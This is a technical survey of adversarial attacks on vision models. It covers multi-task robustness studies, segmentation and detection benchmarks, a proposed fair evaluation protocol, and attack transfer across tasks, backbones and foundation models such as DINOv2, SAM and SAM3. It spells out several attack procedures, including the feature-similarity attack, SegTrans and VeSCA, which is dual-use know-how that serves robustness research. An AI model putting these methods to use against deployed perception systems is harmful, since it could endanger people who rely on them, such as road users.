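With 100 outputs, the gradient shrinks to a tenth if they are independent, but only to about half if their correlation is 0.25. At that correlation, adding more outputs cannot shrink it below √0.25, or 0.50. Even a correlation of 0.01 keeps it from falling below a tenth, whereas 800,000 independent pixels would shrink it to about a thousandth.

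A perturbation that targets 100 independent outputs at once raises each one's loss by a tenth as much as a perturbation made for that output alone. The total loss over all 100 outputs still rises ten times as much as the loss of a single output attacked alone. This result applies to an attacker who wants every output to be wrong. Mao and colleagues draw the bold conclusion that with infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, no adversarial example could fool them all.

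### Limits of the argument

The derivation holds for tiny budgets, but attackers usually have larger ones. In the earlier linear example of FGSM, a budget of 8 raised a score by 1,920. Even a tenth of that, 192, is far more than it takes to change most models' answers. The gradient also changes during the attack. Under cross-entropy, a pixel's contribution to the gradient can grow from 0.05 to 0.95 as its prediction goes from right to wrong, though much of that growth is wasted on pixels that are already wrong.

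Sign-based attacks further weaken the link between gradient length and robustness. Dividing the loss by 100 makes the gradient a hundred times shorter, but FGSM and PGD still produce the same image because they use only the gradient's signs. Cancellation also shortens the gradient, but unlike rescaling, it reduces each step's effect on each output. Gradient length alone can't distinguish cancellation from rescaling, so it is a poor way to compare tasks with different losses.

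The assumption that all gradients are equally long matters too. Suppose one task has a gradient of length 1, and a tester adds an independent task with a gradient of length 10. The average of the two gradients has a typical length of about 5, so by this measure the extra task makes the model five times as vulnerable.

Mao and colleagues also assume that each gradient averages to zero because the model has finished training. Training brings the gradient for the weights close to zero, but the gradient for the image need not be. If the image gradients share an average direction, they will partly align even when the outputs are independent. A single correlation also doesn't always describe the relationship between two tasks well. *UniNet* (Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz, 2021) used attacks to study how tasks in one network affect each other and found that the relationship between semantic and geometric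 tasks is asymmetric.

Finally, the attacker decides which outputs to attack. Someone who wants to erase one pedestrian needs to change the predictions for perhaps 2,000 neighbouring pixels and can give every other pixel zero weight in the loss. The gradients of those neighbouring pixels probably mostly agree.

### What happens when a model learns more tasks

In their most direct test, Mao and colleagues attacked only random subsets of the output pixels of a trained segmentation network on Cityscapes, averaging the results over 20 draws. As the subsets grew, the gradient became smaller and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. The gains came fastest when the subsets were small and their pixels tended to be far apart and weakly correlated, as the formula predicts. Because the network stayed the same throughout, the experiment isolates the effect of the number of outputs, but it doesn't compare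 segmentation with any other task.

Mao and colleagues then trained models on several tasks at once, with a shared backbone and a separate head for each task. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks, the joint gradient generally became shorter as they added tasks, but adding depth estimation made it longer. They attribute this to the large range of depth values, which produces large losses, so this exception illustrates the problem of scale.

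When all of a model's tasks were attacked together on Cityscapes, segmentation mIoU fell to 15.8% for a model trained only on segmentation and 16.4% for one also trained on depth estimation and image reconstruction. The gains on Taskonomy were larger, up to 7 points. Some gain is expected, though, because the attack on the single-task model uses its whole budget on segmentation, while the attack on the multitask model divides its budget among three tasks.

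Attacking one task at a time is a fairer test, and it is also what an attacker with a specific goal would do. The next table shows Cityscapes results at a budget of 4. Higher mIoU and lower depth error mean better performance. MIM is a version of PGD with momentum.

| Attack | mIoU, segmentation only | mIoU, with image reconstruction | Depth error, depth only | Depth error, with segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
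| None | 48.6% | 49.6% | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| FGSM | 26.4% | 26.8% | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.0% | 14.8% | 6.96 | 6.15 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.2% | 11.2% | 10.80 | 9.69 |
| MIM, 100 steps | 9.9% | 10.9% | 12.04 | 10.72 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.0% | 6.2% | – | – |

Adding a second task raises mIoU under every attack here, but only by about a point. Switching the attack from PGD to Houdini lowers the segmentation model's mIoU by five points, so the choice of attack matters much more than the second task.

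The largest experiment used 110 models trained on Taskonomy, each with a main task and one auxiliary task. The attack on the main task was 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 4. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the main task did better under attack than in a model trained on it alone, and the average improvement across all 110 pairs was 10%. Segmentation improved with all ten auxiliary tasks, from 13.4% mIoU to between 13.8% and 19.3%. Image reconstruction got worse with seven of its ten auxiliary tasks.

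The count of 90 is biased in the method's favor. For each pair, Mao and colleagues trained with two different weights for the auxiliary task and kept the more robust model, while each main task had only one baseline. If the auxiliary task had no effect and results varied only by chance, the better of two models would beat a single baseline two times out of three, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. Ninety is still higher, but by about 17 pairs instead of the 35 suggested by comparing it with half of the total.

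Extra tasks also helped models with adversarial training. Under the Houdini attack, mIoU on Cityscapes rose from 17.1% to 19.5% when the model also learned depth. For each batch, the two-task model trained on two attacked versions (one from an attack on segmentation and one from an attack on both tasks), while the single-task model trained on only one, so part of the 2.4-point gain may come from training on more attacked images.

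### The attempt to replicate it

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study under more varied conditions. They trained 935 models on combinations of 11 Taskonomy tasks, usually with equal weights, and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD at a budget of 8. Under L∞ attacks, adding tasks didn't reliably make a model more robust, whether the attack targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable at any budget above 4. With larger backbones (ResNet-50 and ResNet-152), 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than the corresponding single-task models when the attack targeted one task.

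Ghamizi and colleagues did confirm the original finding under L2 attacks, but they used the same number, 8/255, for the L2 budget. Spread evenly over a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, that budget allows each value to change by less than 0.02 on the 0 to 255 scale. The theory therefore held for tiny perturbations, which is the case it was derived for.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest when an attack targets a single task. Mao and colleagues found robustness gains at an attack budget of 4, with auxiliary tasks that had at most a tenth of the main task's weight. Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable gain at a budget of 8 with equal weights. The studies conflict more when an attack targets all tasks at once, because Mao and colleagues reported gains against such attacks on Taskonomy with equal weights and budgets of up to 16.

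Ghamizi and colleagues also tested whether better weights would restore the benefit, using a set that earlier researchers had tuned for clean performance. Their measure is the average relative increase in a task's error:

$$v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{error under attack}-\text{clean error}}{\text{clean error}}\right]$$

The table shows some results for attacks on the first task of each pair. A value of 0.86 means the attack raised the error by 86%. Auto-PGD is the APGD attack that SEA uses.

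| Task attacked | Auxiliary task | PGD, equal weights | PGD, tuned weights | Auto-PGD, equal weights | Auto-PGD, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Depth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Depth | Segmentation | 5.74 | 1.25 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| Surface normals | Segmentation | 7.43 | 6.61 | 12.99 | 12.35 |
| Edges | Segmentation | 12.93 | 6.44 | 135.4 | 125.8 |

The tuned weights look like a strong defence against PGD, but their advantage almost disappears against Auto-PGD, so they mainly made PGD less effective. A second attack, which adjusts each task's weight according to how far its loss has risen, gave a similar result.

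Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that how vulnerable the individual tasks are matters more than how many there are. To support this, they prove that, with equal weights, adding a task can raise vulnerability by at most the budget times the sum of the new task's average gradient length and that of the most vulnerable existing task. This upper limit doesn't prove that vulnerability rises at all. In their experiments, vulnerability rose mostly when they added segmentation, but that was also the only task trained with cross-entropy, so its loss may simply have been on a larger scale.

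They advise choosing auxiliary tasks carefully because, they say, every task has at least one partner that makes it less vulnerable. Their figures contradict this for edges. Under Auto-PGD with equal weights, a model trained on edges alone had a value of 82, while all four models trained on edges and another task had values between 135 and 172.

Mao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but later work is relevant to both papers. *GAT* (2023), the more favourable to extra tasks, describes a way to guide the use of auxiliary tasks during adversarial training. On chest X-rays, it reports that AUC under attack rose from 50% to 83%. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing.) On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it reports 56.2% accuracy under attack. Both are classification problems,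 so the results don't show whether segmentation or detection is harder to attack.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, looked at the attack itself. They found that when an attacker adds up the losses of several tasks, the task with the largest gradient dominates, and in their models that was segmentation. Their remedy is to divide each task's gradient by its current loss before adding:

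$$g=\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x L_i}{L_i}$$

Suppose that at one pixel, segmentation has a gradient of 0.8 and a loss of 2, while depth has a gradient of −0.1 and a loss of 0.1. The gradients sum to 0.7, so PGD makes the pixel brighter. Dividing each gradient by its task's loss gives 0.4 and −1, which sum to −0.6, so PGD makes the pixel darker.

The table shows the results of PGD at a budget of 8 on NYUv2, another dataset of indoor scenes. Each figure is the relative damage averaged over segmentation, depth and surface normals.

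| Attack | Three separate networks | One fully shared backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 28% | 47% |
| Surface normals only | 18% | 53% |
| Depth only | 62% | 106% |
| Sum of all three losses | 51% | 59% |
| Sum after division by each loss | 73% | 89% |

In both models, attacking depth alone did more average damage than attacking the sum of all three losses. In the shared model, it also did more than the balanced attack. If an attack on the sum does little damage to most tasks, the cause may be poor weighting of the losses rather than cancellation between evenly matched gradients. Researchers therefore need to test multi-task models with balanced weights before attributing their robustness to the number of tasks.

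### Segmentation and detection side by side

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* is the broadest comparison of two tasks, covering 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. About two thirds of the evaluations are on detectors, and some test natural corruptions such as blur and fog. For each model, the benchmark takes the worst score across its iterative attacks, which run for up to 20 steps.

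At an L∞ budget of 8, which testers commonly use, almost all the segmentation models fail completely. Having one output per pixel evidently gives little protection at this budget. The benchmark also can't rank the models here, because almost all the scores are close to zero.

Under L2 attacks, which did less damage, segmentation models showed a strong positive correlation between clean scores and scores under attack. For detectors, the benchmark reports a weak positive relationship in one place and none in another. A few detectors with large backbones, such as DINO with Swin-L, scored well on clean images and relatively well under attack.

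The main analysis of detectors uses L∞ attacks, and under these attacks segmentation shows no useful correlation between clean and attacked scores either. The results therefore do not show that accuracy brings robustness in segmentation but not in detection. Even a strong correlation would not show that more accurate models are more robust in relative terms. If every model kept exactly 30% of its clean score, clean and attacked scores would correlate perfectly, but every model would lose the same share of its score.

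A more serious limitation is the choice of attacks. The segmentation models were tested with SegPGD and CosPGD as well as PGD, while the detectors were tested only with general-purpose attacks, mainly BIM and PGD. The benchmark uses these because they run on every architecture without changes, and its paper acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to detection. The paper argues that this doesn't matter much because the goal is to compare models, not to measure absolute scores.

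Yahn and colleagues found that DINO with Swin-L did better than the original DETR under the general version of their AFOG attack but worse under the vanishing version, so DINO's good results in the benchmark may also depend on the attack. The benchmark is more useful for comparing detectors under one standard attack than for deciding whether detection is harder to attack than segmentation.

### A fair protocol

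For adversarially trained models, the choice of dataset can change whether segmentation or detection looks more robust. At a budget of 4, Croce and colleagues' best segmentation models kept 86% of their clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC and 54% on ADE20K. Li, Chen and Hu's best Faster R-CNN, a detection model, kept 58% of its clean AP on COCO. Segmentation looks much more robust than detection when measured on PASCAL VOC, but slightly less robust when measured on ADE20K.

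A fair comparison has to keep everything the same except the task, and then attack each task as well as possible:

1. Start all tasks from the same backbone weights and train them on the same images. COCO is a reasonable choice because it has boxes, object masks and joint positions for people, and a tester can merge the masks into a segmentation map. Train each model several times from different random starts, since a one-point difference may be chance.
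2. Repeat the comparison with the backbone frozen. The features are then identical, and any remaining gap must come from the head, the loss, the post-processing or the score.
3. Use the same resolution. Mao and colleagues kept image sizes equal in their comparisons because the number of input values affects robustness. Apply the budget to the original photograph, before any cropping or resizing. A top-down pose estimator may enlarge a small person to fill its input, and a budget applied to the enlarged crop would give the attacker many more values to change.
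4. Match the goals. Test one attack that tries to ruin the whole output and another that tries to remove a single pedestrian. For the second, the share of pedestrians lost means much the same in every task, as long as the test includes only people whom all the models find in the clean image.
5. Fit the attack to the task. Segmentation needs several pixel weightings, detection needs losses that cover all candidate boxes, and pose estimation needs losses at every stage. If one model performs several tasks, attack each task alone as well as all of them with balanced weights.
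6. Run each attack until the score settles, even if one task takes 20 steps and another 200. An equal number of steps would favour the task that is slower to attack. Report the number of steps separately as a measure of cost.
7. Use several budgets, including small ones such as 0.5, 1 and 2 for models without a defence. At 8, most of them score near zero and the comparison has nothing left to measure.

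The scores then need a common scale. Dividing the attacked score by the clean score is a start, but it ignores what a model could score without looking at the image. If road and buildings fill most of every photograph, a model that always gives the same answer can reach a high pixel accuracy. A corrected measure subtracts this chance score from both:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{attacked score}-\text{chance score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{chance score}}$$

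The tester can estimate the chance score by giving every test image the best single answer, such as the most common class at each pixel or the average pose. The invented figures below show the effect.

| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Chance | Attacked ÷ clean | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, pixel accuracy | 92% | 74% | 70% | 80% | 18% |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 75% | 15% | 3% | 20% | 17% |
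| Detection, mAP | 55% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pose, PCKh | 88% | 26% | 20% | 30% | 9% |

Without the correction, an attacked segmentation model appears to keep either 80% or 20% of its performance, depending on which score is used. The correction makes the two figures nearly equal. It also makes the pose estimator look less robust than the detector, rather than more. A corrected value can be negative, which means the model does worse under attack than if it had ignored the image.

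The same formula works for errors, where lower is better. It avoids a problem with Ghamizi and colleagues' measure, which divides the increase in error by the clean error. Suppose an attack reduces two segmentation models to an IoU of 20%, one from 80% and the other from 50%. Their errors rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8, which gives vulnerabilities of 3 and 0.6. The better model looks five times as vulnerable, although both end at the same score. Also, segmentation error can't exceed 1, while depth error has no upper limit, so the Auto-PGD results of 0.91 for segmentation and 17.17 for depth don't mean that depth is easier to attack.

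Even after the correction, a point of mIoU isn't equivalent to a point of mAP. But the budget has the same unit in every task, so the clearest single figure is the budget at which a model loses half of its score above chance. If that budget is 0.5 for segmentation and 1 for detection, the detector withstood twice the change to the image. The tester should then double the number of steps and try another loss on the detector. If the detector's budget also falls to 0.5, it was only slower to attack.

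## Checking whether an attack built for one task works on another

A black-box attacker can compute a perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and use it against the target. The perturbation may have to transfer between models of the same task, such as two detectors, or between tasks, such as from a detector to a segmentation model. Many cross-task tests change the backbone along with the task, so it can be unclear which change made an attack fail.

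Transfer can fail because the two models use different features. One backbone may recognize a pedestrian mainly by outline and another by texture, so a perturbation that disrupts the outline leaves the second model working. Models also differ in how much they use an object's surroundings. A segmentation model that has lost the features of a cyclist may still label the cyclist correctly because of the bicycle underneath. Two heads can also use different parts of the same features, so a perturbation that changes only the parts a detector's head uses may have little effect on a segmentation head. Heads differ within a task too, but usually less than between tasks.

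### Early results

In 2017, Xie and colleagues tested their perturbations on other networks. Some transferred to networks with different training data, a different architecture or even a different task, from detection to segmentation or the reverse. Transfer was strongest between networks with the same architecture. Adding several perturbations together often improved transfer, though this usually makes the total change to the image larger.

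In 2018 experiments, perturbations computed on classifiers transferred only weakly to detectors and to instance segmentation models, which produce a separate mask for each object. Xiao and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations rarely transferred even from one semantic segmentation model to another. But Li, Bai and colleagues reported in *Regional Homogeneity* (2019) that perturbations with nearly uniform values within each region of the image transferred well from segmentation to detection.

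These findings are hard to reconcile without tests that vary the backbone and the task separately.

### Changing the task or changing the backbone

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer among six object detectors and five instance segmentation models. They computed perturbations on each model and ran all eleven on the perturbed images. They used 1,000 driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset and 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16. The table gives the mAP for five of the models. R50 is the convolutional backbone ResNet-50, and Swin-T is a small transformer backbone.

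| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, R50 (detection) | RetinaNet, R50 (detection) | Mask R-CNN, R50 (segmentation) | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T (detection) | Mask2Former, Swin-T (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 28.7% | 19.8% | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, R50 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| RetinaNet, R50 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.5% | 7.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, R50 | 8.8% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 20.7% | 9.7% |
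| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 24.7% | 23.1% | 13.4% | 22.4% | 2.8% |

The perturbation built for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced RetinaNet, another detector with that backbone, to 8% of its clean score. Mask R-CNN, which uses the same backbone for a different task, also fell to 8%. But Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone kept 53%. In this test, the attack transferred about as well to a different task as to the same one, but much less well to a different backbone.

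Moving an attack from detection to instance segmentation is an easy case of cross-task transfer, because the tasks are closely related and Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN have similar heads. But similar heads can't be the whole explanation, since a perturbation built on RetinaNet, which has no proposal stage, left Mask R-CNN with only 3% of its clean score.

Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the perturbation for Mask R-CNN left Faster R-CNN with 29% of its clean score. The perturbation for Mask2Former transferred worst, but it left Mask2Former itself with 13% of its clean score. The attack may have been too weak, so its poor transfer is weak evidence of how well the other models would resist a better one. The budget of 16 is also twice the usual 8, and transfer could differ at the smaller budget.

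### Transfer within segmentation

The backbone matters just as much when the task stays the same. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on one segmentation model, the surrogate, and tested them on others, using four architectures and three backbones. They say attacks fail to transfer because of context and because the perturbations fit the surrogate's features too closely.

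Their attack, SegTrans, tries to address both problems by hiding most of the image from the surrogate. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle in each and turns the rest black. At each step, it makes five such versions, adds up their cross-entropy losses and updates the perturbation. Blacking out an object's surroundings leaves the surrogate less context for recognizing it. Because the visible parts keep changing, the perturbation can't depend on one fixed set of features.

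In the next table, the surrogate is FCN, an early segmentation network, with ResNet-50, and the target is DeepLabV3+ with the deeper ResNet-101. The dataset is PASCAL VOC, the budget is 8, and the target's clean mIoU is 75.6%. The last column gives the root mean square change per colour value, calculated from the image quality figures that Song and colleagues report.

| Attack | Target's mIoU | Typical change |
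|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.7% | 3.3 |
| SegPGD | 34.3% | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 36.5% | 3.3 |
| EBAD (several surrogates) | 25.7% | 3.3 |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 24.5% | 6.2 |
| SegTrans | 13.0% | 7.5 |

SegPGD and CosPGD, designed for white-box attacks on segmentation, transfer hardly better than plain PGD. SegTrans does the most damage, but it uses nearly the whole perturbation budget, while PGD uses less than half. Some of its lead may therefore come from larger changes to the image, and running PGD with larger steps would show how much. EBAD does nearly as much damage as MI-FGSM while changing the image about half as much, but it takes about twice as long per image as the other attacks.

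In Song and colleagues' results, this target's mIoU under SegTrans ranged from 2.1% to 50.7% depending on the surrogate, which suggests that the choice of surrogate matters, although they state that it has little effect. An attacker who guesses the backbone correctly needs to know little about the rest of the network. A perturbation computed on FCN with a MobileNet backbone reduced DeepLabV3+ to 0.9% mIoU when DeepLabV3+ also used MobileNet, but only to 31.1% when it used ResNet-50 and 40.6% when it used ResNet-101.

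### Attacking the shared features

If the backbone matters most, an attacker can ignore the heads and try to change the backbone's features as much as possible. This attack uses no task loss and needs no labels. It is a particular concern for vision foundation models, which are large backbones, trained on broad data, that many developers download and reuse for different tasks.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, minimize the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and attacked images:

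$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Here f is the backbone and μ is its average output over a set of training images. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the backbone on the training images and average the features to get μ.
2. Run it on the clean image, subtract μ and store the result.
3. Run it on the current attacked image, subtract μ and compute the cosine similarity with the stored features.
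4. Take a small gradient step that lowers the similarity, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 50 steps in total.

Subtracting μ matters because some backbones produce features that all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose each image's feature vector has two numbers, the average is (10, 10), and two images have features of (11, 9) and (9, 11). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical. After subtraction they become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their cosine similarity is −1.

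The published steps leave out adding a little random noise to the copy of the clean image from which the attack should start. At the clean image itself, the similarity is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero.

A linear head, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, shows why one perturbation can harm several tasks. Suppose the centred features contribute 6 to "car", 2 to "person" and −3 to "road". If the attack flips the sign of every centred feature, so that the cosine similarity is −1, the contributions become −6, −2 and 3. The ranking reverses and "road" gets the highest score, unless constant terms in the head outweigh the change. The attack doesn't use the head's weights, so the same reversal would happen in any other linear head on that backbone. Real attacks don't always reach −1, and many heads aren't linear, so the damage varies.

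The experiments used DINOv2, a transformer backbone that divides an image into small patches and returns one token for each patch, plus a "class token" that summarizes the whole image. Pulfer and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and trained a classification head and a segmentation head on PASCAL VOC. The perturbations had a typical size of about 2.5 per colour value. The table gives classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU for a small and a medium version of DINOv2.

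| Attack | Small, classification | Small, segmentation | Medium, classification | Medium, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% | 97.0% | 80.8% |
| On the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| On the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% | 43.9% | 8.9% |
| On the class token | 7.9% | 19.2% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| On the patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

The attack on patch tokens ruins both tasks. It is about as strong as the attack designed for each task, and slightly stronger against segmentation on the medium model. The attack on the class token is weaker on both tasks, so the attacker's choice of features matters.

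The attack on the classification head did 85% to 93% as much damage to segmentation as the attack on the segmentation head, so an ordinary classification attack can carry over to segmentation when the backbone is frozen and the heads are simple. Only the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy above 40%, had the limited reach that the paper attributes to task-specific attacks.

Small differences between the attacks are weak evidence of which is stronger. Another table in the paper lists the segmentation attack's result as 11.8% instead of 9.2% for what appears to be the same small model. At 11.8%, it would be slightly weaker than the attack on patch tokens. The earlier tests of segmentation models also showed that the result depends heavily on the loss, so a better segmentation attack might restore a clear lead.

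### Where the general attack is weaker

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, add depth estimation, in which the model predicts the distance to every pixel. Their attack has two terms. The first multiplies each attention weight on the clean image by the corresponding weight on the attacked image and adds up the products:

$$L_{\text{attention}}=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{r,c}A^{\text{clean}}_{h,r,c}\,A^{\text{attacked}}_{h,r,c}$$

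Here h is an attention head, one of several sets of attention weights that the layer computes in parallel, r and c are two image tokens, and n is the number of tokens. The attack lowers this sum. Suppose a token gives three others weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the clean image. If the attack leaves these weights unchanged, the sum for this token is 0.66. If it changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum falls to 0.17, because most of the attention has moved to a token that received little before.

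The second term pushes the final features, or embedding, away from those of the clean image. The formula as printed would pull them together, but the text makes clear that they are meant to move apart. The attack runs for 250 steps and rebalances the two terms at each step.

The next table gives the results at a budget of 8, with segmentation tested on ADE20K and depth on NYUv2. The last column shows the combined attack's damage divided by the task-specific attack's damage, a measure that Pulfer and colleagues also use.

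| Task | DINOv2 version | Clean | Task-specific attack | Embedding only | Attention only | Combined | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU | Small | 42.0% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Segmentation, mIoU | Medium | 45.0% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Depth, error in metres | Small | 0.49 | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 46% |
| Depth, error in metres | Medium | 0.46 | 2.74 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 39% |

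On segmentation, the general attack matches the task-specific one, but both degrade the model so much that the comparison can't show which is stronger. On depth estimation, the general attack does less than half as much damage as the task-specific one. On classification, it is slightly weaker when tested on other transformer backbones with a perturbation budget of 2. On one backbone, it succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 99.9% for PGD on the classification loss.

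The gap may arise because segmentation outputs labels while depth estimation outputs distances. Moving the features far enough in almost any direction makes a pixel's label wrong, and moving them further adds nothing to the score. A depth error keeps growing if the attack keeps pushing the predicted distance the same way, and finding how to do that requires the depth head's gradient. A general attack is therefore a poor substitute for a task-specific test when the output is a number. Pose estimators that regress coordinates might behave similarly, but neither study tested pose.

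Silva and colleagues found that attacking attention worked better for segmentation and depth, while attacking the embedding worked better for classification. Attacking attention alone succeeded on only 86.4% of images for one classifier. They suggest that tasks with detailed outputs depend more on how parts of the image relate, whereas a classifier mainly needs a summary of the image. Which features to attack therefore depends partly on the task, even though the attack uses no task loss.

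General attacks also seem weaker when the answer doesn't depend entirely on the image. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image backbone of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 95.9% to 76.0%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. On questions that asked for neither a number nor a yes or no, it fell from 76.9% to 41.6%.

### Backbones that further training has changed

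Perturbations computed on a public backbone can be much less effective against a classifier whose developer has fine-tuned the whole backbone. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public version of DINOv2 and tested them on classifiers built from it. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% when the classifier used the public backbone unchanged. It was 10.4% when the developer had fine-tuned the backbone with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights in place. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it was 92.4%. Two other backbones gave similar results, with 84.5% and 87.3% after full fine-tuning. Perturbations computed with the classification loss reduced accuracy further for those two, to 75.7% and 77.1%.

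Most attacks also failed when the foundation model was changed. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 backbones and found that transfer between them was rare and followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same model, but still often failed. Silva and colleagues also found little transfer between a transformer and a convolutional version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Perturbations computed on the transformer version prevented the convolutional version from ranking the right caption first for only about 6% of images.

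Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) changed both the task and the weights in *Bridging the Task Gap*. They used CLIP for retrieval, where the model finds an image's caption, and DenseCLIP, a detector trained further from CLIP's weights. Both used a ResNet-50 backbone, and the budget was 8. Recall here means the share of images for which the right caption ranks first.

| Perturbation computed on | Detection, mAP | Retrieval, recall |
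|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Both, with the losses added | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| DenseCLIP first, then CLIP | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Each perturbation ruins the performance of the model it was built for but barely affects the other model, even though the two backbones have the same design and a common origin. According to the paper, perturbations from detection and segmentation often transfer better than those from retrieval. This table shows the reverse, with the CLIP perturbation removing 15% of the detector's score and the DenseCLIP perturbation removing only 9% of CLIP's.

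Adding the two losses also fails, because the detector's gradient outweighs CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem in models trained on several tasks. Liu and colleagues instead attack the models one after the other. The first ten steps attack DenseCLIP with a budget of 6, and the next ten attack CLIP with a further change of up to 2. This works because CLIP needs only a small perturbation. When the order was reversed, with each model's budget unchanged, CLIP kept most of its recall because the larger second perturbation overwrote the first.

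The two-stage attack shows that one perturbation within a budget of 8 can defeat two models that perform different tasks and don't share weights. This isn't evidence of transfer, because the attack uses the weights of both models. Its exact strength is uncertain because the mAP in the table corresponds to a loss of 78.8%, while another table in the paper gives 89.8% for the same setting.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with transfer in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. Their surrogate was the image encoder, or backbone, of SAM, Meta's model for segmenting whatever object a user points to. The targets were models that other developers had built from SAM, some with the original encoder and some with adapted or fully fine-tuned ones. The budget was 10.

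The VeSCA attack searches for a region of damaging perturbations instead of a single one. It builds four groups of four perturbed images, keeps the images in each group spread out, and uses a random mixture of the images in a group as the attacked image. It also includes a term that pulls the features towards the average of 40 images from SAM's training data, since gradients from images unlike that data, such as satellite photographs, may be unreliable. In one comparison on shadow segmentation, adding this term nearly doubled the target's error.

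| Target | Measure | Clean | Attack on all of SAM | MI-FGSM on the encoder | VeSCA on the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow segmentation | Balanced error | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| Road mapping from satellite images | Recall | 67.9% | 47.1% | 34.1% | 20.0% |
| Segmentation from text descriptions | mAP | 51.3% | 46.4% | 42.1% | 28.9% |

Attacking all of SAM transfers worse than attacking only its encoder, probably because the perturbation also fits SAM's decoder, which the targets may not use. This supports attacking the features rather than the surrogate's task loss. The damage still varies widely across tasks. The shadow model gets most pixels right even under attack. Its balanced error, the average of its error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, is 13.2%, which is much worse than before the attack but well below the 50% that guessing would give. Qin and colleagues call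 SAM a single point of failure for the models built on it, which fits the road-mapping result much better than the shadow result.

Full fine-tuning can block transfer, but knowing that a model was fully fine-tuned doesn't tell you how far its weights moved. A developer who relies on fine-tuning for protection should test it by computing a perturbation on the public backbone and applying it to the finished model's input. The test image should go through each system's normal preprocessing, because Pulfer and colleagues say their attack doesn't survive resizing or flipping. If a detector and a segmentation model resize a photograph differently, it is harder to fool both with the same perturbed image, even if their backbones are identical.

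### When a prompt sets the task

A promptable segmentation model performs different tasks depending on the user's prompt. SAM3 accepts a point on an object, a box around it or a short phrase such as "yellow bus". A point or a box gives the object's location, but with a phrase the model has to find the object first. An attack that works with one kind of prompt may fail with another, even though the model's weights are the same.

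*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks on SAM models became much less effective when the prompts varied. SAM3 has a detector that estimates whether the requested object is present, and the new attack lowers this estimate under all three kinds of prompt at once. For each kind, it first finds the version that is hardest to attack. With text, for example, a language model suggests phrases with similar meanings, and the attack uses the one SAM3 responds to most strongly. The attack also disrupts the model's memory of earlier video frames.

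Zhou and colleagues computed a single universal perturbation with a budget of 10 on videos from one dataset, SA-CO, and tested it on other datasets as well.

| Prompt | Test dataset | Video, clean mIoU | Video, attacked | Single images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SA-CO | 68.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Point | YouTube-VOS | 85.3% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
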